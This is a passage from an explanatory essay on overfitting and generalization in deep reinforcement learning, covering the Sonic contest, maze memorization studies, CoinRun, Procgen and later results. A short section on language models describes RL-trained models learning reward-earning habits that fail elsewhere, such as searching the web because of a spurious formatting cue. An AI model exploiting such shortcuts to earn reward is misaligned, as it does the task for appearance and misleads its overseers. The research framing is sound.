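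Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push an object around a wall, in that order. They began with a network that could already do the last two jobs. Ordinary fine-tuning gave virtually the same results as training from scratch. When they added a penalty for drifting from the network's original choices in situations from the earlier training, the robot completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

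They found the same problem in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Ordinary fine-tuning made a pretrained agent worse, while fine-tuning with a penalty of this kind raised its score from 5,000 to over 10,000. The penalty that worked best in NetHack applied to the situations the agent was currently in. It failed completely on the robot task because it pushed the agent to copy the old network's behaviour in the first two jobs, which that network had never learned.

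Sonic has the conditions for this kind of forgetting. Every episode starts at the beginning of the level, so the agent may spend a long time on the first few obstacles before it needs what it knows about others. The contestant behind aborg saw his agent get worse during its first 150,000 timesteps on a new level. Pretrained Rainbow agents may also have filled their replay buffers with too much successful play. Wołczyk and colleagues also got good results on the robot task by keeping examples from the earlier training in the buffer, and doing the same might have given the Rainbow agents more varied data.

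Joint PPO still retained some of what it learned on the training levels. It beat plain PPO on 10 of the 11 test levels, and the two differed only in their initial weights.

### Acting well when the level is unfamiliar

The remaining explanation would apply even to an agent that had mastered its training levels and forgot nothing. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it learns to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better choice. In a new zoo, with a map in an unfamiliar style, it may read the map correctly only 80% of the time. Looking through the windows would then be better, but the robot has learned to use the map.

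The robot has seen too few maps to be sure of reading a new one correctly, so the otters' location is in effect partly hidden from it, even though the map shows where they are. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability.

They tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. It loses a point for each wrong guess and then guesses again about the same picture. Suppose a new picture is 60% likely to be a boot, 30% a sandal and 10% a sneaker, and the game stops after 20 guesses. An agent that always says "boot" loses 20 points whenever the picture isn't a boot, for an average loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. An agent that tries "boot", then "sandal", then "sneaker" loses only 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average.

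An agent that knows the answer to every training picture never has to recover from a wrong guess, so training doesn't reward it for learning to try a different answer after a mistake. DQN learned to repeat its answer instead. On new pictures, it either guessed right immediately or kept giving the same wrong answer, and it did worse than a version that worked down the list of possible answers.

In general, the score to expect on an unfamiliar level is an average over all the environments that are still possible given the training data $D$:

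$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in a possible environment $M$. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy optimal in one of these environments can do arbitrarily worse on this average than the best policy. Making the agent act more randomly does not fix this in general, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

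A practical method called LEEP trains four policies on different overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. The combined policy can still choose any action that at least one of the four favours. On four games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in three and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on unseen mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this. Combining several policies without the penalty also helped, but less, so part of the gain may come from averaging.

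Something similar to the repeated wrong guess may have happened on Sonic's Hydrocity Zone, Act 1, where both versions of Rainbow apparently got stuck at the same place in every run and JERK did far better. JERK goes left when it stops making progress, which wastes time on a familiar level but is sensible on an unfamiliar one. Overconfidence from earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two Rainbow agents had no earlier training.

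### What the Sonic data can tell apart

Poor learning is the clearest problem in the Sonic data because it appears on levels where the agent had as much practice as it could use. The data also make it unlikely that the scoreboard was the main reason for low zero-shot scores. They are weaker evidence about the contest scores, since Song and colleagues tested fixed policies, while contest agents had a million timesteps to unlearn a bad cue.

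Wrong cues and implicit partial observability are hard to separate because both predict what Nichol and colleagues saw during joint training, when scores on the training levels kept rising while zero-shot scores stayed nearly flat. A researcher could try to separate them by hiding the background in one experiment, and leaving the image unchanged but using a method such as LEEP in another.

If forgetting was a serious problem, penalizing drift from the pretrained policy during fine-tuning should raise the final score without changing the zero-shot score. Nichol and colleagues fine-tuned joint PPO without this penalty, so we can't tell from their results how much it forgot.

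OpenAI's Sonic experiments and those of Song and colleagues all used the same 47 training levels, so we can't tell from them whether training on more levels would have made agents rely less on wrong cues or be less uncertain on new levels. A clock that is a useful guide to 47 levels would be nearly useless for thousands.

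## Were agents being tested on their own training data?

Most reinforcement learning research before 2018 tested agents on the levels they had trained on, so an agent that used Sonic's clock to choose its moves would have kept its high score. In April 2018, Nichol and colleagues complained that the field tended to "train on the test set". That complaint was at least seven years old, and was first made about researchers who tuned their algorithms to the test, then later about agents that memorized their levels.

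### Tuned algorithms and memorized levels

In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can do well in a test without doing well in the range of situations the test represents. They worried mainly about designers, who can run a public simulator as often as they like and adjust an algorithm until it suits that one environment. They called this environment overfitting. In their extreme example, a designer could submit an agent that already contains the best policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. That agent would beat every agent that has to learn. They were not much worried about an agent's policy fitting its training data too closely, since a simulator can supply fresh data for every test.

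Whiteson and colleagues also showed that testing in a single environment can hide a useful ability. Some learning algorithms divide the range of possible sensor readings into tiles, so they need to know how wide that range is. The researchers compared a version that adjusted the range as it learned, a version with one very wide range, and a "cheater" that was given the correct range each time. They tuned all three on 25 randomly altered copies of each of three standard tasks and tested them on 100 others. The adaptive version roughly matched the cheater and easily beat the wide-range version. In a single fixed environment, it would have had no such advantage, because the designer could have found the range by experiment and set it by hand.

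They proposed testing agents on environments drawn from a distribution. In the open version, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many samples as they like. In the secret version, designers get a few samples, and a neutral organizer tests their agents on others. Whiteson and colleagues thought secrecy gave the best protection but would probably work only for one-off events such as competitions, since nobody could keep the environments hidden for years. Three Reinforcement Learning Competitions had already used varied environments, including one where agents had to hover a helicopter in wind of unknown speed. OpenAI's contest was close to the secret version.

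By 2017, researchers working on Atari were worried about a cruder problem, that a program could score well by replaying button presses without interpreting the screen. One such program, the Brute, had outscored the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games, according to Machado and colleagues. To address this, they chose sticky actions over random starting positions, because methods like the Brute still perform well when only the start varies.

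OpenAI's wording was also an established joke. In his February 14 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) quoted a quip that deep reinforcement learning was the only area of machine learning where it was "socially acceptable to train on the test set". He added an example from his own work, in which he and his co-authors had trained an agent to play a two-player mathematical game against a perfect opponent. The agent did well, but its performance dropped against an opponent that made mistakes.

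OpenAI announced the contest on April 5, seven weeks after Irpan's essay. OpenAI's objection to the usual tests combined two separate faults, memorizing and having many settings to tune. An agent that has memorized its levels will fail on new levels of the same game, whereas an algorithm with settings chosen for Sonic might learn any Sonic level quickly but do badly on another game. Since every level came from the Sonic series, the contest tested for memorizing much better than for tuning to one game.

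### Perfect scores on familiar mazes

At almost the same time, four Google researchers ran the clearest experiment on memorization. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a maze game in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The highest possible reward was 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10 to 10,000 mazes while a separate program kept testing the current network on other mazes, without using the results for training.

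They then made a second version that an agent could master only by memorizing. In each training maze, each object's reward had a 50% chance of being reversed. An object might be bad in maze 17 and good in maze 18, but it would be bad every time the agent returned to maze 17. Learning about objects in general couldn't help the agent, so it had to recognize each maze. The table gives the average reward of the three best agents in each setting on the simplest type of maze.

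| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training mazes | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training mazes | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all the agents look identical when tested on their training mazes, but on new mazes they range from useless to perfect. A network also learned 1,000 mazes with random rewards almost perfectly, which shows how much it can memorize.

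Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the randomness that researchers added to Atari games would expose overfitted agents. They put such agents back in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both, and the scores stayed high. A repeated action moves the agent slightly off its usual path, but the agent can observe its new position and steer back, since it is still in a maze it trained on. The Brute can't recover this way because it follows a list of button presses.

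Randomness during training did little to prevent memorization either. Random starts and sticky actions each raised scores on new mazes a bit, but agents could still fit the random rewards almost perfectly when they had few mazes to learn. However, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) found that random actions during training clearly helped agents generalize in CoinRun, the benchmark that OpenAI built after Sonic. Even then, researchers still need to test an agent on unfamiliar levels to find out whether it has generalized.

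The type of network also mattered. Zhang and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with one that has separate connections for every part of it. After training on 1,000 normal mazes, both scored 2.1 on those mazes, but on new ones the convolutional network scored 2.0 and the other 1.6. Convolution suits this kind of game because an object is worth the same wherever it appears. A larger convolutional network memorized random rewards better than a smaller one (scoring 1.6 instead of 1.2 on 10,000 mazes), but still did at least as well on new normal mazes when trained on 100 or more. An agent that can memorize a lot therefore doesn't necessarily generalize badly. This seems to conflict with the results of Song and colleagues, whose networks generalized better the less they could memorize, though the two groups measured memorization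 differently.

### Simulated robots

Some tasks offer much less to memorize. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained PPO on Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. The box's position depended on a random seed. They trained agents with between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others, then repeated the test with random noise in the agent's observations. Rewards in Thrower are negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

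| Training seeds | New seeds | New seeds, noisy observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.4 | −100.0 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −106.3 |
| 10 | −52.7 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −93.7 |

Five box positions were nearly as good as 100. The researchers found good generalization throughout in Reacher, where an arm only has to touch a target, so testing in the training conditions would have been accurate enough.

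In the noisy column, the agent trained on 100 positions did about as badly as the agent trained on one position did without noise. Passing a test on new box positions therefore did not guarantee that an agent could handle a different kind of change.

Harder tasks needed more variety in training. When the researchers put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one to aim for, a gap between training and test scores remained even with 100 seeds. They also made a game out of photographs and handwritten digits, in which the agent uncovered a hidden image by moving a small window over it and had to name what the image showed. A gap remained with 10,000 training images of digits. Amy Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual simulated tasks contain too little noise and too few misleading patterns to be a demanding test of overfitting.

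Training the networks to also predict the next state and reward widened the gap in Thrower and created one in Reacher. The hope had been that an agent with some model of its world would cope better with new conditions.

### Old games with small changes

Many Atari cartridges came with several versions of the same game, which the programmers had included to keep people entertained. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the standard version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine variants, five of which are in the table.

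Farebrother and colleagues also continued training on each variant for another 50 million frames. In one set of runs, they had used regularization in the first stage to discourage the network from fitting its training data too closely. They regularized with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights.

| Game and change | Standard agent, no further training | From scratch, 50 million frames | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned after regularized training |
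|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| *Freeway*, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| *Hero*, starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 497 | 4,105 |
| *Breakout*, invisible bricks | 43 | 68 | 69 | 96 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 259 | 754 | 926 | 1,034 |

In *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a road, and going up while avoiding the cars is a sensible plan in every version. The agent had evidently learned something narrower, because it scored 0.2 in the faster traffic, where repeating a single action scores 5.0. Farebrother and colleagues also tested it at intervals during training. Its scores on the faster versions rose and then fell as it kept improving on the standard one, which is stronger evidence of overfitting than a low final score.

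Fine-tuning reveals much more of what the agent had learned. On four of the five variants in the table, fine-tuning the ordinary agent worked better than starting from random weights, and regularization improved the result on all five. Joint PPO had behaved similarly on Sonic, where long practice hardly changed its first attempts but helped it learn. But some of the fine-tuned agents' advantage in the table comes from their extra 50 million frames. With 100 million frames on the *Hero* variant, an agent trained from scratch scored 5,027 and beat both fine-tuned agents.

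The zero-shot test was also harsh, because an agent trained on only one version of a game cannot learn which features will stay the same in another.

### Levels made by a program

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) varied the training levels instead. They used a simple dungeon game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to take a key to a door without being killed. The game came with five human-made levels, and the researchers wrote a program to generate more. These are the average scores on the five human-made levels after 60 million timesteps of training.

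| Training | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 |
| Generated levels | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 |
| Highest possible | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The agent trained on level 0 nearly mastered it but did worse than random play on three of the other four levels. The agent trained on generated levels performed more evenly, but was mediocre. Neither agent in the last two training rows had seen level 4, and the one trained on the four human-made levels did better there than the one trained on an endless supply of generated levels.

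An agent can overfit to the program that makes its levels. In *Frogs*, a version of the road-crossing game *Frogger*, Justesen and colleagues made each new level slightly harder after a win and slightly easier after a loss. The agent learned to win 57% of the most difficult generated levels but none of the five that people had designed. An agent trained on generated levels of *Solarfox*, a game about collecting gems, had much less trouble with the human-made ones. The researchers could not fully explain why the *Frogs* agent did so badly, but they found that one of the human-made levels starts with a river, which their generator never produced.

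### When testing in the training environment is fair

The criticism accurately described common practice. Pineau (2018) presented a survey of 50 reinforcement learning papers from that year's main machine-learning conferences in the talk *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* on December 5, 2018. Only 10% of the papers used any kind of held-out test data, though some of the others may not have needed to.

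Irpan pointed out that anyone who only wants to do well in one environment is free to overfit to it. If a company wants to cut the power use of one data centre, it doesn't matter if the agent would fail in another building. Whiteson and colleagues preferred to call this "fitting". In their terms, an algorithm overfits only if it is tailored to the test at the expense of the situations it is meant for, which can be few.

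They also saw a limit to this defence. If there is only one environment and the designer knows it completely, there is nothing left to learn, and a planning method could calculate what to do. Researchers who only wanted high scores on Atari, for example, would have used a standard search method, which tries out moves in the emulator before choosing one and, as Irpan noted, easily outscores DQN.

Researchers mostly wanted a better learning algorithm, and this is the best defence of the Atari tests. As Farebrother and colleagues describe it, the challenge was to use one algorithm on as many games as possible without knowledge specific to any of them. Each game is then one trial of the algorithm, and the trained agent is a by-product. The test set is made up of new games rather than new levels, which is why the Arcade Learning Environment originally separated games for tuning from games for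 testing. By this standard, DQN's results on 49 games were sound evidence that it could learn many different tasks, but not that any of its 49 networks could cope with a change to its game.

This defence relies on that split, but researchers often neglected it, as Machado and colleagues had complained. In Pineau's survey, only 20% of papers explained how their settings were chosen, and 60% gave all the settings for the algorithms used for comparison. Whiteson and colleagues had warned in 2011 against tuning an algorithm to its test, and testing each agent on new levels would not have solved this problem.

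Scores from the training environment can also mislead researchers who only want to compare algorithms. In the maze experiments, the two types of network tied at 2.1 on 1,000 familiar mazes, and only testing on new mazes revealed that one had learned more general skills. A researcher who picks the algorithm that learns fixed levels fastest may well be picking the one that memorizes best.

Memorizing isn't always a defect, though. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues compared it to riding a bicycle, which people do without thinking about each movement. On a bicycle with reversed steering, the habit is useless, and a rider may need months to relearn. But the rider notices at once that something is wrong, whereas the overfitted agents in these experiments weren't trained to notice.

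### What the contest added

Others had criticized testing agents on their training data before OpenAI did, and earlier contests had also used unseen levels. Justesen and colleagues list two other competitions that did so, one based on the shooting game *Doom* and the other on a large collection of simple 2D games. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues were already writing their paper on the maze experiments when OpenAI announced Gym Retro, so the contest did not prompt the experiments. They welcomed Gym Retro's separation of training and test levels as exciting progress.

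The contest and its benchmark added a test of learning on new levels. Most experiments in 2018 froze the agent after training and recorded how badly it did in new environments. OpenAI's agents kept learning on the test levels, so researchers could compare training on other levels first with learning only on the test level. The contest also let the public try to improve both approaches, and a well-tuned Rainbow agent came to rival the agents that had trained on other levels.

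The Sonic results demonstrated overfitting less clearly than the maze results. Joint PPO earned only about half of the available points on its Sonic training levels, so poor generalization was hard to separate from poor learning. The maze agents had perfect training scores, so their whole shortfall on new mazes was a failure to generalize. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, which introduced CoinRun, nevertheless described agents trained on the Sonic benchmark as great at the training levels and poor at the test levels without fine-tuning.

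The benchmark's most direct influence was inside OpenAI. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that CoinRun was "most directly inspired by the Sonic Benchmark", and three of that paper's five authors had also worked on the Sonic report. The Sonic benchmark's 11 test levels are public and fixed, a weakness that Whiteson and colleagues' two methods were designed to avoid. Researchers who use the benchmark for long enough can tune their algorithms to those levels, and there are no new Sonic levels to replace them.

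### Language models

The same question now arises for language models trained with reinforcement learning. A typical environment gives the model tasks, tools such as a search engine, and a program that scores the result. The model can learn habits that earn reward there but fail elsewhere, as Sonic agents did when they relied on the clock.

A held-out set of questions can be too similar to the training set to test a language model's generalization, much as the generated levels of *Frogs* were for Justesen's agent. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* searched the web for maths questions that had the formatting cue of factual ones. New questions from the same environment would not have exposed this habit, because the cue would still have appeared only where searching was right. A stricter test would hold out whole environments, with different tools, formats and ways of scoring.

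## How many levels must an agent train on before it can handle new ones?

In OpenAI's experiments after the Sonic contest, agents usually had to train on thousands of levels of a game before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones. The number depended on the game and the network, and ranged from about 4,000 for a simple platform game to about 64,000 for a maze game. The Sonic benchmark's 47 training levels were too few to answer the question, so OpenAI wrote its own games, in which a program makes the levels.

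### CoinRun

The first of these games was CoinRun, which OpenAI released in December 2018. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and touching any obstacle is fatal. An episode lasts at most 1,000 timesteps. The program builds each level from one of about four billion seeds.

CoinRun is also much simpler than Sonic, which makes its results easier to interpret. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms could learn to play all its levels nearly perfectly, given enough training levels and time. A low score on new levels would mostly be due to a failure to generalize, whereas the Sonic agents had also learned their training levels poorly.

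The researchers used PPO to train eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth that got a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps, regardless of how many levels it had, then played 10,000 test episodes with no further learning. The researchers repeated this five times with different training sets. They also compared two networks, the small one from DQN and the deeper IMPALA network. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin.

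| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents with the small network overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and a small gap between their performance on training levels and new ones remained even at 16,000. The deeper network had almost closed this gap at 4,000. After training on 1,000 levels, it did better on new ones than the small network did after training on 8,000 (84.0%). But with only 100 training levels, the deeper network did as poorly on new levels as the small one.

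The agents with small training sets had plenty of practice on each level. The agent with unlimited levels saw about 2 million of them, at roughly 130 timesteps per attempt. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would attempt each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times. Spreading the same amount of play over more levels made the small network worse on its training levels but much better on new ones.

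A 67% success rate on new levels is also less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI later trained an agent on CoinRun with the screen hidden, and it earned about half of the maximum reward. An agent can therefore reach the coin quite often after learning little more than to run right and jump.

Cobbe and colleagues found that the number of levels needed was different in two other games. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across a larger level, and the agent may have to retrace its steps. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, but the gap nearly disappeared with 6,400 training levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the nearby squares, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. Agents trained on 64,000 mazes solved 98% of new ones.

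### Narrowing the gap with fewer levels

Researchers who train image classifiers have several standard ways to discourage overfitting. Few people used them in deep reinforcement learning, presumably, Cobbe and colleagues suggest, because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. With separate test levels, the benefit could show up. The researchers tried several methods on agents with 500 CoinRun levels and the deeper network:

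- **L2 regularization**, a penalty on large weights, noticeably reduced the gap.
- **Dropout** also reduced it, but by less. The best setting switched off a random 10% of the network at a time, and agents with dropout needed twice as long to train.
- **Data augmentation** covered random rectangles of each picture with random colours, so that the agent could not depend on any one part of the screen. This improved results on new levels.
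- **Batch normalization**, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of data, gave a significant improvement.
- **Added randomness** helped more than any of the others. In one version the program sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In another, PPO gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied. The two worked about equally well.

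Combining L2 regularization, data augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, which suggests that all three address much the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining randomness with the other methods and did not know why. Agents with added randomness learned more slowly, so they trained them for 512 million timesteps, twice the usual number.

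### Why the numbers don't apply directly to Sonic

Sonic agents may have needed fewer than 4,000 Sonic levels, because Sonic levels take longer to play than CoinRun levels. An expert CoinRun agent finishes a level in 50 to 500 timesteps, while a Sonic episode can last 4,500. If a typical CoinRun level takes 150 timesteps and a typical Sonic level takes 1,500, then 47 Sonic levels contain as much play as 470 CoinRun levels. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, the deeper network reached the coin in 80% of new levels.

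Even this comparison is rough, because different stretches of one Sonic level share scenery and objects, so ten stretches of Green Hill offer less variety than ten separate CoinRun levels. Sonic also has far more kinds of obstacle to learn. The CoinRun numbers are for zero-shot play, whereas Sonic agents could keep learning on the test levels. Two CoinRun findings still carry over. Training on 100 levels was not enough even in that much simpler game, and more practice on the same levels did not make up for having too few.

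### Procgen

A single game is a narrow basis for conclusions about learning algorithms. In 2019 OpenAI followed CoinRun with Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun and draws on the style of Atari and Gym Retro games. In *Miner*, for example, the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders, and in *Heist* the player finds coloured keys in a maze to unlock a gem. Procgen was meant to have variety both between games and within them, whereas the Atari collection had little variety within each game. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues argued that sticky actions were only a superficial remedy for memorization in Atari games, because the agent still encounters nearly identical situations.

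The researchers tested their argument by making Procgen more like Atari. The agent played the levels in a fixed order, moving on when it succeeded and returning to the first level when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, though it rarely got past the 20th. When they then put the levels in random order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

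The standard test of generalization trains an agent on 500 levels of one game for 200 million timesteps, and then tests it on levels drawn from everything the program can make, with no further learning. An easier version uses 200 levels and 25 million timesteps. It takes about three hours on one graphics card, compared with about 24 for the full version. OpenAI chose 500 because that is roughly where agents begin to generalize, so improvements should be easy to detect. To combine different games into one score, it rescales each game's results:

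$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R$ is the agent's average reward per episode, $R_{\min}$ is the reward an agent can earn without seeing the screen, and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best possible reward. In CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, so an agent that reaches the coin in 80% of levels averages 8 points and has a normalized score of 0.6.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small sets, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Larger networks learned faster and generalized better, while the small network from DQN almost completely failed to learn.

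In many games, agents trained on more levels eventually did better on those training levels too, whereas in supervised learning, adding examples usually makes the training set harder to fit. The researchers attribute this to the easy levels in a large training set, where the agent can learn skills it needs for the hard ones. In each of eight games, they trained PPO on a single hand-picked hard level, and it earned no reward in 200 million timesteps. Joint PPO may have got stuck at the same obstacles on some Sonic training levels partly because the small training set had no easier versions of those obstacles to learn from.

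An algorithm that learns one level quickly may be a poor choice for learning from many. Rainbow was much better than PPO at learning a single Sonic level from scratch, but with its usual settings it struggled to learn anything useful on Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the variety of levels made Rainbow's updates too erratic. Averaging the updates over eight parallel workers gave better results, but PPO was still more consistent across the 16 games.

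Algorithms built for rapid adaptation also need many levels. Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent with a memory that played each level twice, so it could explore in the first episode and go straight to the goal in the second. It learned to do this only after training on enough levels, and it too needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. At the standard 200 or 500 levels, it overfitted badly.

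### The 2020 competition

The competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 was stricter than the Sonic contest in two ways. First, entrants submitted the code for training an agent and could not include a trained network. Second, the organizers ran that code on four games that entrants had never seen as well as on the 16 public games, whereas every level in the Sonic contest came from Sonic games. An algorithm tuned too closely to the public games would do badly on the hidden ones.

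For each game, the code had 8 million timesteps and two hours on one graphics card. In one track the agent could train on only 200 levels, and in the other it had an unlimited supply. Both tracks tested it on 1,000 random levels. Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report the normalized scores of the ten finalists and OpenAI's PPO baseline. These are five of them:

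| Entry | Algorithm | Trained on 200 levels | Trained on unlimited levels | First score as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI (winner) | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 | 79% |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 | 79% |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 | 61% |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 | 53% |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 | 54% |

The winners, from the Toyota Research Institute, used Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO. PPO trains both a policy and an estimate of the return to expect from each screen. Phasic Policy Gradient trains that estimate partly in a separate phase, which lets it reuse the same data more times. The team also shifted the images by small random amounts, rescaled the rewards, and penalized actions that left the image unchanged.

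Even the winning entry scored about a fifth lower when it had only 200 levels. Joao Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, so learning quickly from unlimited levels is a different skill from generalizing from a small sample. Finalists could submit different code for each track, though, so some of these differences may come from changes to the algorithm.

Tuning mattered a lot, as it had in the Sonic contest. The runner-up in the 200-level track, MSRL, kept the basic PPO algorithm but changed its settings, enlarged its network and added L2 regularization. These changes raised the score from the baseline's 0.200 to 0.529, about four fifths of the way to the winning score. MSRL found no benefit from data augmentation, although the winners did.

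*NeurIPS 2020 Procgen Competition*, an account by one of the winners, describes another familiar problem. The team was only seventh on the public leaderboard, which covered fewer games than the final. The writer suspects that some rivals had overfitted to the leaderboard's games. The winners also took advantage of the leaderboard. It revealed something about scores on the hidden games, and where the best settings for hidden and public games differed, they chose the ones that suited the hidden games. (The account places the team second in the 200-level track, but the organizers' table places it first.)

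### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent agents score much higher on Procgen, and much of the improvement comes from making learning more stable. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model to predict the results of its actions and improves its policy by practising inside that model. Some Sonic contest entrants had tried the same general idea with little success. With 50 million frames on each Procgen game, Dreamer beat tuned versions of Phasic Policy Gradient and Rainbow, even though it used the same settings for over 150 tasks, including Atari and *Minecraft*. But Dreamer trained on unlimited levels, so the result measures how well it learns from endless variety, not how many levels it needs.

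*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) changed the geometry in which the network represents the game. Each action can lead to several situations, so the number of possible futures grows exponentially. Ordinary space can't hold such a tree without distorting it, but hyperbolic space has more room because its volume also grows exponentially with distance. Earlier hyperbolic agents trained badly because points far from the centre produced huge updates, which PPO's limit on policy changes failed to contain. The new agent, HYPER++, keeps the points from moving too far out and uses a more stable version of the geometry. Like Dreamer, it predicts the probabilities of different ranges of return instead of a single number. Its return on Procgen test levels was 52% higher than that of earlier hyperbolic agents. Since the changes were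 designed to stabilize training, part of that gain probably comes from learning the training levels better.

A third project automated the design of the learning algorithm. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replace the hand-written rule for updating an agent with a neural network. They trained this network on the experience of many agents playing 57 Atari games, then used the resulting rule to train new agents on Procgen, which had played no part in its discovery. They report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms across several benchmarks. The rule generalizes from Atari to Procgen, but the agents still learn each Procgen game by playing it.

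These results can't be ranked because they come from different amounts of training and different comparisons. A generalization gap or test score can also be hard to interpret by itself, as Keshari (2026) showed in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* using PPO agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million timesteps. Keshari compared their scores on new levels with those of random play on the same levels. He also tested each agent both by sampling actions from its policy and by always taking the most probable action.

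| Game | Random play | Actions drawn by probability | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FruitBot* | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| *Miner* | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| *CoinRun* | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| *Heist* | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In *Miner*, the same network is either five times as good as random play or worse than random play, depending on whether the tester always takes its most probable action or allows some randomness. Without randomness, an agent may keep repeating the same mistake. A team in the 2020 competition had seen its agent get stuck this way. Keshari checked the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them tested agents on new levels, and nine of those made no explicit choice between the two methods.

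The *Heist* agents were no better than random play on new levels. When Keshari trained them longer, to 25 million timesteps, their average on the 200 training levels reached 6.94, about twice the random score there, but their score on new levels did not change. Keshari's agents had little training and lacked the usual rescaling of rewards, so they are weaker than the best Procgen agents. But in a game like this, a small gap between training and new levels could easily be mistaken for generalization if nobody measured random play.

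### A coin that never moved

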